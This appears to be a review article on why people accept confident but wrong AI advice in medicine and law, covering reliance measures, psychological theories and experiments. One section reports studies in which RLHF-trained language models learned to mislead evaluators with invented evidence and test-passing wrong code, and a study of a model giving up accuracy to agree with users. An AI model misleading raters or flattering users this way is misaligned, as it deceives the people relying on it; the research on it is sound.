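# Why people accept confident but wrong AI advice in specialist fields, and what helps them catch it

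## What over-reliance on machine advice is and how it is measured

Over-reliance on AI means accepting or acting on advice from an AI system when that advice is wrong. The problem is worst in medicine, law and other specialist fields, where people consult an adviser because they cannot work out the answer themselves, and so have little to check the advice against. Psychologists and engineers were already studying over-reliance on automated machinery by the 1990s. Experiments on AI advice multiplied from about 2020, and chatbots have since brought such advice to the general public.

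One example is a warning in Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat foods. The Guardian described it in *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026). The warning looks sensible to someone without medical training, because the pancreas helps with digestion and doctors tell plenty of other patients to cut down on fat. To notice the error, a reader would have to know that people with this cancer have trouble keeping weight on, and why that matters for treatment. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called the advice "completely incorrect", as Search Engine Journal reported. According to the Greek outlet LiFO, she explained that someone who followed it might take in too few calories, struggle to gain weight, and then be unable to tolerate chemotherapy or possibly life-saving surgery.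 Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots and that the vast majority of its summaries are accurate. That may well be true, but a patient who reads a wrong summary may see nothing in it that distinguishes it from the others.

The summaries come from a language model, the kind of AI system that chatbots are built on, which produces text in answer to a request. Developers train the model on a large body of text to predict what comes next, then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. Both stages favour text that reads like a good answer. Developers also reward correct answers where a computer can check them, as in mathematics, but few questions about a patient's diet can be checked this way. The same process therefore produces true and false sentences, in the same grammar and tone. The ratings can make this worse. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance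 to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct. The researchers also doubt that better models will solve the problem, since the mistakes that remain are likely to be more convincing.

### Reliance, trust and bias

In this literature, reliance is a behaviour. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines it this way and distinguishes it from trust, which is an attitude. A person may follow the advice of a bank adviser they distrust because it seems the best option available, or reject a particular recommendation from an adviser they generally trust. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do with the advice.

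Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, means rejecting or ignoring advice that is right. Automation researchers have long treated the two as a pair, calling over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which is demanding because a person must tell right advice from wrong in each case.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that, under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems are expected to stay aware of this tendency in themselves. Automation bias is only one possible cause of over-reliance. A patient may follow the warning about fat because a computer produced it, or because nothing they know contradicts it and deferring to a source that is usually right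 can be a rational choice. An observer would see the same behaviour either way. People can also show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and prefer human predictions even when an algorithm has the better record.

### Doubting, checking and acting

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates two steps that can stop a person from acting on a wrong answer. Skepticism means recognising that the answer may be wrong or needs checking. Verification means checking it against another source, and people can attempt this without finding the error. Reliance is whether the answer affects what the person decides.

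A patient who wonders whether the warning about fat is right is skeptical. Checking it on a hospital's website is verification, which can fail if the page covers a different pancreatic disease or the patient misreads it. Reliance is whether the patient then eats as advised. None of these steps guarantees the next. People may follow an answer they suspect is wrong because they lack time or a better option, and they may reject an answer without finding anything wrong with it.

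Experiments mostly measure only reliance, the last step in this sequence. Blanchard and colleagues classify 18 studies of people using AI for some practical goal. All 18 examine reliance, six also examine verification and two also examine skepticism, by their classification. The other ten examine only reliance. The reviewers also note that experimenters more often tried to change skepticism or verification than measured them directly.

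Suppose a warning label reduces the share of people who follow a wrong answer. People may have checked the answer and found the mistake, or they may have become warier of all advice and started rejecting good advice too. A researcher who records only final choices on wrong answers cannot tell which happened, and so cannot judge whether the label helped overall.

Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish between features of an answer that can prompt doubt, such as a contradiction or a missing source, and the answer's subject, which can prompt doubt as when a person knows that chatbots often get legal citations wrong. None of the studies they reviewed varied only the subject, so these studies don't show whether people check an answer about drug doses more closely than one about train times.

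### Uptake and resistance

Most experimenters measure reliance with a procedure from older research on human advisers. The participant answers a question alone, sees the advice, and answers again. If the question has two possible answers, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible sequences. In four of them the person and the AI agree from the start. It is hard to measure reliance from those four because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, the person may have relied on the advice or simply held the same view already.

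Schemmer and colleagues drop the four cases of agreement and build two rates from the rest. They call them relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). Plainer names are correct-advice uptake and wrong-advice resistance:

Correct-advice uptake = (cases in which the person was wrong, the advice was right, and the person switched to it) ÷ (all cases in which the person was wrong and the advice was right)

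Wrong-advice resistance = (cases in which the person was right, the advice was wrong, and the person kept the right answer) ÷ (all cases in which the person was right and the advice was wrong)

Both run from 0 to 100%, and higher is better. Subtracting resistance from 100% gives a narrow measure of over-reliance, the share of right answers that people gave up for wrong advice.

Many researchers count over-reliance more broadly. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Ten used the two rates. Another ten counted every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the person had already made the same mistake alone. The remaining two sorted all eight sequences by whether the AI's influence was beneficial or detrimental. A figure such as 40% over-reliance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which cases were counted.

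### Sensitivity and response bias

Neither uptake nor resistance alone measures how well a person distinguishes good advice from bad. Someone who always accepts the advice scores 100% on uptake and zero on resistance, and someone who never accepts it scores the reverse.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool for studying how well an observer picks out a signal from noise, separates that ability from a general readiness to say yes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who must spot inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give the formulas for advice. Let H be the share of right advice that people accept when they started out wrong, which is the same as uptake. Let F be the share of wrong advice that they accept when they started out right, which is 100% minus resistance.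 Then:

Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Response bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means people accept wrong advice as often as right advice. A negative c means they lean towards accepting advice, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting it.

The formulas can change how a result looks. In the experiment that introduced the two rates, Schemmer and colleagues asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The 100 participants who saw advice without explanations had an uptake of 29.6% and a resistance of 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues took the high resistance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But a resistance of 71.9% means that participants switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as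 they switched to right advice. These group averages give a d′ of about 0.04, which is close to no discrimination. Participants in this group mostly kept their first answer, whether the advice was right or wrong.

Berger and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern when they pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions about subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and news headlines. When the AI disagreed and was right, people adopted its answer in 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own in 80%. Those averages imply a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a clear bias towards rejecting advice. Right advice was also far more common than wrong advice. In these data, under-reliance led to more wrong answers than over-reliance. People missed a chance to correct a mistake in about 14 of every 100 decisions, and gave up a right answer in fewer than 3.

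That conclusion may not apply to chatbots, because nearly all of the ten AI systems were classifiers that gave a label or a probability without a fluent written argument. Also, in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a patient who types a question into a chatbot often has no first answer. Answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. Researchers also test it as a remedy for over-reliance, so the standard way of measuring the problem may reduce it.

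The measures are also harder to apply to chatbots, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out. A conversation has no single moment at which the user accepts or rejects the advice, and a long reply can be mostly sound with one bad sentence in it. The rates work best when a researcher can reduce the advice to one checkable claim. A subtler problem with d′ is that H comes from cases in which the person started out wrong, and F from cases in which the person started out right. As a result, people who feel surer of themselves when they are right will get a positive d′ even if they never examine the advice.

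### How a good average can hide bad switches

An invented example shows how the measures are related. A person answers 200 yes-or-no questions with advice from an AI that is right on 160 of them. Alone, the person would be right on 60% of the questions the AI gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. The person never changes an answer that matches the AI's.

| Person's first answer | AI advice | Cases | What the person does | Right at the end |
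|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96 | Keeps the answer | 96 |
| Wrong | Right | 64 | Switches in 48 | 48 |
| Right | Wrong | 24 | Keeps the answer in 12 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
| Total | | 200 | | 156 |

Uptake is 48 out of 64, or 75%. Resistance is 12 out of 24, or 50%. Sensitivity comes to about 0.67 and response bias to about −0.34, so this person has some ability to tell good advice from bad and leans towards accepting it. Accuracy rises from 60% to 78%. An equation from Berger and colleagues gives the same figure. Writing p for the person's accuracy alone and a for the AI's:

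Final accuracy = p × a + p × (1 − a) × (1 − F) + (1 − p) × a × H = 0.48 + 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.78

The gain of 18 percentage points is 48 mistakes corrected minus 12 right answers lost. A more stubborn person who accepts the AI's correction in only 36 of the 64 cases, but never gives up a right answer, also finishes with 156 correct. The two people have identical accuracy, so the total doesn't show that the first abandoned half of the right answers the AI challenged.

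The person in the table scored 78%, but someone who accepted every piece of advice without reading the question would get 160 right, or 80%. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either does alone, so this person's reliance fails their test. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use a related benchmark, the best result obtainable by combining the information in the person's and the AI's predictions. Here the two disagree in 88 cases and the AI is right in 64 of those, so someone who knew only the two predictions should side with the AI every time. To beat 80%, the person would have to know something more about the particular case.

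Someone who accepts all of the AI's advice also loses all 24 of the right answers that it contradicts. Compared with the person in the table, they correct 16 more mistakes but lose 12 more right answers. Whether that is better overall depends on how much harm each error does. In medicine, one missed tumour can do more harm than several unnecessary tests, but accuracy counts every error equally. For this reason, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports uptake and resistance alongside accuracy. Accuracy is still the usual measure, reported in 16 of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis.

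### Why half-wrong experiments cannot give a rate of harm

Researchers need many examples of wrong advice to measure resistance, but a good AI system gives few. The system in the hotel-review experiment was right 86% of the time. If Schemmer and colleagues had chosen each participant's 16 reviews at random, the advice would have been wrong on about two, and the participant would have started out right on perhaps one of those. Instead, they selected reviews so that the advice was wrong on exactly half. Other researchers plant errors in the advice to get enough wrong examples. Both methods are sensible ways to study how people respond to wrong advice, but they cannot show how often people encounter it.

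The rate of harm in ordinary use is the product of three quantities: the share of answers that are wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accept, and the share of accepted errors that hurt someone. The experimenter sets the first and estimates the second. The experiment usually doesn't cover the third, because nobody is treated or sued based on the answers. In the 200-case example, the person ends up agreeing with the AI in 28 of the 40 cases where it is wrong, or 70%, including 16 in which both were wrong from the start. At the same rate, the person would end up agreeing with 35 wrong answers in every 100 if half of all advice were wrong, but with 1.4 if 2% were wrong, a 25-fold difference.

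The 70% could also change with how common wrong advice is. In signal detection theory, the best threshold for raising an alarm depends on how common the signal is and how bad each kind of error is, as the formulas in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) show. Suppose accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. If half of all advice is wrong, a person should reject an answer when the evidence is even slightly against it. If only 2% is wrong, the person should wait for evidence that is 49 times as likely to appear with a wrong answer as with a right one. Someone who follows this rule will therefore accept a larger share of the wrong answers when errors are rare.

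An experiment in which half the advice is wrong may overstate how many errors people accept in daily life and understate how easily they accept any one of them. It is uncertain how much people adjust to the error rate, since they first have to sense how often the advice fails. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, gave participants feedback on two practice reviews but none on the 16 that counted.

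Figures on over-reliance in ordinary use are scarce. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models screen 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI went wrong, and found that reports involving over-reliance had increased as AI spread. Calculating a rate would also require counting the occasions on which people took AI advice and came to no harm. For health advice, even the reports may be missing. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI guidance harms someone, no record exists outside the platform, users have no way to report it, and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences.

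## Theories of why people accept advice they cannot check

Researchers have proposed at least six explanations for why people accept wrong advice. Five concern the person who reads it, and one concerns how developers train the model that writes it. Several can be true at once, but each points to a different remedy. For example, a quicker way to check would help someone who skips checking because it takes too long, but not someone who never considers that the answer might be wrong.

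### Judging the writing instead of the content

According to the theory of cue substitution, people who can't tell whether medical advice is right judge its accuracy by its fluency, detail, confidence and technical vocabulary. This works tolerably well with human advisers, because someone who knows no medicine will usually struggle to write like a doctor. A language model, however, writes like a doctor even when its answer is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues call this "expert mimicry" and count citations, neat structure and assertive phrasing as part of it.

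Even people whose job is to assess answers seem to be swayed by how well supported an answer looks. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators scored chatbot answers over three rounds against separate criteria such as groundedness and usefulness. They tended to prefer dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant, and they merged the criteria into a few overall impressions. Ordinary users, who are trying to finish a task, probably look less closely.

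Users can also pick up technical vocabulary from an AI tool. *Diptych* (2026) describes one that helps people compare music recordings. After using it, people wrote longer judgments with more references to transients, compression and stereo width, but experts did not support these judgments any more than the plainer ones people had written before. Someone who hears such a judgment second-hand is even less likely to notice how weak its basis is.

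These observations are consistent with the theory but don't test it, because longer answers with more references may also differ in content. A proper test would compare a wrong answer with the same answer rewritten in a more expert style. If the theory is right, more people should accept the rewritten version, and the effect should be largest among those who know least about the subject. Finding no effect, or an equal effect on specialists and lay people, would count against the theory.

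### The cost and benefit of checking

People may also skip checking because it isn't worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) draw on behavioural economics to argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer, or of working it out alone, against the benefit of getting it right. People may do this without being aware of it. On this view, over-reliance is a choice that depends on circumstances rather than a fixed weakness of the human mind.

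An invented example shows how the sums work:

Value of a check = chance the answer is wrong × chance the check finds the error × loss from acting on the error

Suppose an answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, a check has a 50% chance of finding the error, and acting on the error would cause a loss of 1,000. The check is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10. If the chance of error is 10%, the check is worth 50. For someone who values the time and effort of checking at 20, the check is worthwhile only in the second case.

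For a lay person, the middle term, the chance of recognising an error, is often low. A patient who would recognise the error only one time in ten gets a value of 2 from the same check on the same 2% risk. People may therefore check least in the fields they know least about, even when the stakes are high and they have no bias towards machines. They also have to guess the first term, the chance that the advice is wrong, and will check too little if they guess too low.

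Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI whose suggestions were right 80% of the time. In a pilot, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time, so participants had little reason to follow the AI blindly. Across five studies with 731 people, the researchers varied the difficulty of the maze, the ease of checking the suggestion and the reward for a right answer.

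In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the AI's path was highlighted on the maze, because they could see a wrong path go through a wall. As the researchers had predicted, highlighting made no difference in the smallest mazes, since people could solve those easily anyway. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to follow than highlighting and led to more over-reliance. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version. Raising the bonus for each right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. In the final study, participants gave up more pay for highlighted paths than for written ones, and more for highlighting in harder mazes.

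Contrary to two predictions, highlighting did not reduce over-reliance in medium-sized mazes, and its effect in the largest mazes did not depend on how much people enjoyed effortful thinking.

The maze experiments are good evidence that people respond to how much effort checking takes. They are weaker evidence about medicine or law, because anyone who checks a maze can see that a path goes through a wall, and so would nearly always find the error. A patient may carefully reread a mistaken warning about dietary fat and still not see what is wrong with it.

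Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos suggest in *To Trust or to Think* that people, by contrast, rarely analyse each recommendation and instead develop general rules about whether and when to follow the AI. A person might decide once that a chatbot is good enough for health questions and never reconsider. The bonus experiment can't show which account is right, because the bonus stayed the same within each half of a session, so participants could have adopted one rule for each half. A better test would change the stakes unpredictably from one question to the next. Participants would check the high-stakes questions more if they weigh each case, but not if they follow a general rule.

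### Default trust in conversation

Both accounts assume that the person has at some point considered that the advice might be wrong, but often they may not have. Blanchard and colleagues cite research by Clare and Levine (2019), who found that people in cooperative conversation seldom wonder, unprompted, whether what they hear is true. This is a sensible default, since most people are honest most of the time and conversation would be exhausting otherwise.

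People have a safeguard against bad advice, which Sperber and colleagues named epistemic vigilance in 2010. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) describes it as the ability to filter out unreliable information by assessing its credibility, coherence and relevance. Human advisers can give cues that help with this assessment. A friend who is unsure tends to hesitate, and someone who is making things up may contradict themselves.

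*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that vigilance works much less well with language models than with people. People use expressions of doubt such as "probably" fairly consistently, but models likely do not, and users can't see how a model reached its answer. The paper adds that a chatbot's cooperative tone may make it seem trustworthy and put people even less on guard.

An answer can also mislead by leaving something out. Ibrahim and colleagues point to the philosopher Paul Grice, who described how listeners draw conclusions from what a speaker does not mention. A patient who reads that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid fat may assume that a helpful adviser would have mentioned any danger of losing weight. The patient may then feel reassured, even though the model has not judged weight loss to be safe.

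If default trust is the main problem, making checks easier will do little until something prompts doubt. A contradiction or an odd detail should make people check even when little is at stake. Evidence that people regularly check plausible answers without any prompt would count against the theory, but researchers so seldom measure skepticism that evidence is scarce either way. The maze experiments are not a good test because participants had already seen the AI make mistakes during training, and the researchers emphasised that they could reject its suggestions. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites research in which users knew that models make things up but scrutinised answers only in high-stakes situations. That looks more like deciding whether a check is worth the effort than like simple trust.

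*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* proposes another explanation, which it calls deferred trust. People who see human advisers as biased or unreliable may turn to AI because it seems more competent or neutral. They can be vigilant about advice from doctors but not about advice from AI. This account predicts that people who distrust the professions will rely on AI most, and it would be wrong if they distrusted chatbots just as much.

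### Automation bias and complacency

The idea of automation bias comes from studies of aviation and healthcare. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes Mosier and colleagues, who distinguished two kinds of error that automation bias causes. A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong instruction from the system, and an error of omission by missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

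A patient who gives up fat because a search summary wrongly advised it makes an error of commission. If a chatbot lists the drugs that interact with a prescription but leaves one out, and the patient takes that drug, the patient makes an error of omission. Measures of uptake and resistance cannot record this second error, because the patient received no wrong advice to accept or reject.

Complacency is a related idea about attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the automated one competes for their attention. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks, and near the end of a shift. Wickens, Clegg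 and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, studied the first failure after a long run of correct performance. They used wrong advice to trigger automation bias and missing advice to reveal complacency.

Unlike cue substitution, these theories predict that people will follow wrong advice even when they know enough to reject it. A mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, supports this. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 82% to 46% when the suggestion they believed came from an AI was wrong. Lack of knowledge cannot explain that drop, although knowledge did offer some protection, since inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell to about 20%.

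*Check the box!* reports that in flight-simulator studies, automation bias declined when people were responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, and that crews were as prone to it as individuals. The first result fits the cost-benefit account equally well, since responsibility makes a right answer worth more. The second suggests that adding another person does not help if both people rely on the same machine.

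It is unclear how much of this applies to chatbots. A pilot monitors an automated system while doing other things, whereas a patient asks a question and reads the reply. Divided attention therefore seems a poor explanation for the patient's mistake, though a good one for a busy doctor's. If unhurried people with only one task missed as many errors as busy people, complacency would not explain either group's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion* presents it as plausible that fluent language worsens automation bias, but none of the studies it reviewed tested this directly.

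### Aversion and appreciation

Algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human advisers to algorithms, is the opposite of what we would expect from a general bias towards machines. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found it especially strong after people had watched the algorithm perform, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake.

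*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported the opposite, that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that the earlier paper is about how people respond after seeing an algorithm make an error, although others have cited it as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general.

If aversion depends on seeing errors, people will develop it in fields where errors are obvious but not in those where they most need it. People can tell the next day that a weather forecast was wrong, but someone who takes bad dietary advice during cancer treatment may lose weight and blame the illness. People may also see a chatbot fail at something trivial and stop using it for tasks it does well.

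### A third system of thought

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) propose a broader theory. Many psychologists divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add System 3, the reasoning an AI does, which they define as external to the brain, automated, data-driven, and dynamic (it responds to the person using it).

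Shaw and Nave's main concept is cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts the AI's answer with little scrutiny and treats it as their own judgment. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person strategically hands over a limited task, such as arithmetic to a calculator. In their theory, fast, fluent and authoritative answers encourage surrender, while answers that violate expectations can prompt people to think harder. People who surrender should do well when the AI is right and badly when it is wrong, and Shaw and Nave found this pattern in their experiments.

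One objection to Shaw and Nave's System 3 theory is that it gives a new name to ordinary deference. Shimabukuro, in a commentary written with the help of the AI model Claude, notes that philosophers had already argued in 1998 that outside tools can form part of a person's thinking. Shimabukuro also argues that Shaw and Nave never show how the theory's predictions differ from those of automation bias. Shaw and Nave say their theory goes further because it covers the decision to delegate, trust or override in real time, but Vasconcelos and colleagues had already modelled much the same decision in terms of costs and benefits.

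The objection seems right about the evidence so far. Anyone who often follows an adviser will do better when the adviser is right and worse when it is wrong, whether the adviser is a doctor, a textbook or an AI. A more telling experiment would give people the same right and wrong answers from a chatbot, a human expert and a printed page. If people gave all three equally little scrutiny, a third system would not be needed to explain the results. If they questioned the expert and the page but not the chatbot, Shaw and Nave would have found something new.

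The distinction between surrender and offloading is useful whether or not the concept of System 3 is. Considering an answer before accepting it (offloading) is different from copying it (surrender), even if the answer is wrong in both cases.

### Training that rewards convincing answers

The theories so far take the advice as fixed, but developers also shape it when they use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these ratings, then scores the first model's answers during training. If raters favour convincing answers, right or wrong, training could make the first model more persuasive without making it more accurate.

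Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models that are now well out of date. One model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. People then judged the models' output from before and after training. For the passages, the researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had the passage in front of them and three minutes per question. For the programs, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes each and could run their own tests.

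They tried two reward models for the passages. One imitated people's judgments on this task, and the other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because their evaluators mostly relied on simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
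|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments on this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training, so they were not trying less hard. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, whereas the original sometimes started by defending one choice and ended by defending the other. Programs written after training were harder to read, and wrong ones could still pass every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

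Later work has weakened this result considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they regard as major bugs in the code. Their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, explains that the training software cut the passages so short that the model usually could not have worked out the answer. The reward model did not receive the passage at all, so both models had little information beyond how convincing an argument sounded.

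Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on general preferences with full passages, a newer model and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy and reward both rose during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy dropped sharply, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text was not the only cause. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators, so they have not shown that the effect is absent elsewhere.

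In a reply printed with that account, the original researchers say that shortening text is common in popular training software. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. That explanation is a poor defence of the claim that they had studied standard training, but it describes lay people who rate medical answers fairly well. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback.

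More recent evidence comes from users' ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different instructions. On a test in which a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a different answer, the model was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy above agreement, and 59.6% of the time with no special instructions. About 400 people then each used one version of the model to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails. They rated the more accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the version without special instructions, and trusted it less.

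Training a model on such ratings would push it away from the more accurate behaviour. However, versions told to agree and validate did not score significantly higher than the model's ordinary behaviour. The tasks also lacked the kind of right answer a medical question has, so the study does not show how people would rate a medical chatbot that corrected them on a fact.

The incentive is real, but nobody has reliably estimated its size in current models. The theory predicts that errors will become more convincing when raters cannot check the answers, and less so when developers can reward correctness directly. The theory would be wrong if models trained by lay raters and by well-informed ones made equally convincing mistakes.

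### When deference is reasonable

Accepting advice that one cannot check is often reasonable. As the example of 200 questions showed, someone who can't tell which of a better adviser's answers are wrong does best to accept them all. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that where AI outperforms people, someone who follows it blindly is likely to do about as well as someone who uses its explanations to evaluate each answer.

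The earlier example can show both the strength and the weakness of the argument. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong. Acting on a wrong answer does 1,000 units of harm, and a check takes 20 units of time and trouble and finds half of the errors. For a patient with no idea which answers are wrong, a check prevents only 10 units of harm on average, which is less than the effort it takes, so the patient is better off accepting every answer, including the 20 wrong ones.

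Suppose a nurse feels doubtful about half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. Only 10 of the 108 doubtful answers are wrong, so rejecting them all would discard 98 right answers. But checking a doubtful answer is worth about 46, so the nurse should check all 108, and will find about five of the errors. Even a fairly poor sense of where the errors are makes checking worthwhile, but the patient lacks that sense.

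The argument also depends on the alternatives. Besides using a chatbot or guessing, a patient may be able to ask a pharmacist or read a hospital's website. A chatbot's advice can therefore be much better than the patient's own guess and still not be the best available.

The more serious difficulty is that errors are not spread evenly. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that a system which can discuss anything seems competent at everything, which hides its weakness in particular fields. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* makes a similar point about diagnostic systems, which may be just as confident when they make a wrong prediction about a case unlike those in their training data. A chatbot that is wrong 2% of the time overall might be wrong 10% of the time about a rare disease. For a patient with that disease, a check is worth 50, well above its cost of 20, but the patient cannot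 know that the 2% rate does not apply to them.

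## Experiments with the public on medical and legal advice

If lay people cannot tell which answers are wrong, we would expect them to trust wrong answers about as much as right ones. Researchers can test this by showing people answers of known quality and asking what they think of them, or by letting people question a chatbot themselves and seeing what they conclude.

### Ratings of medical answers

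In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 patients' questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer the public, along with a doctor's reply to each. They had GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that predates ChatGPT, answer the same questions. Four physicians graded the AI answers, and the researchers used those grades to class 56% as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. They then ran three experiments, with about 100 people each, using 30 doctors' replies, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. Every participant read ten questions, each with one answer.

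In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

In the second, participants did not know who had written the answers. They said whether each one was valid and rated it from 1 to 5 in several ways. For the last three ratings, they imagined they had asked their own doctor the question.

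| Rating | Doctors' replies | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

The high-accuracy AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' replies on validity, trust and completeness. The low-accuracy AI answers did not differ significantly from either on any of these measures. People were not significantly more willing to follow the advice in one kind of answer than in another.

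Participants may still have noticed some difference, since they called 8 percentage points fewer of the low-accuracy answers valid. The gap was about the same among the 100 new people in the third experiment. If calling an answer valid counts as accepting it, these figures give a sensitivity of about 0.5, close to the 0.4 implied by the data that Berger and colleagues pooled. But unlike the people in those data, these participants accepted nearly everything (a c of about −1.4), probably in part because they had no answer of their own to defend and risked nothing by calling a stranger's medical advice valid.

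### Could a lay reader have noticed the errors?

Some of the low-accuracy answers may have contained no errors. The physicians could grade an answer "Yes" (everything in it is accurate), "Maybe" (it is debatable or depends on the situation) or "No" (it includes something inaccurate). An answer with three grades of "Maybe" and one of "Yes" counted as low in accuracy, although none of the four physicians had found anything false in it. To see what was wrong with such an answer, a reader would have to know that doctors disagree about the treatment, or that it suits only some patients.

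Other answers were doubtful in ways that only someone with medical knowledge would notice. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The AI replied that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by draining the air through a tube. Surgeons do use lung reduction for emphysema, a lung disease with a similar name. A reader who doesn't know that these are two different conditions has no reason to question the AI's reply, and its cautious wording makes it look careful.

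The doctors' replies, by contrast, had obvious faults. One, about taping an American footballer's fingers, misspells "circulation" and runs several instructions together. Another repeats most of the patient's question before answering it. Participants also found the doctors' replies harder to understand. Length does not explain the ratings, since all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words. The doctors' replies were quick forum posts, so we can infer little from the result about how people would compare an AI with a doctor in a consultation.

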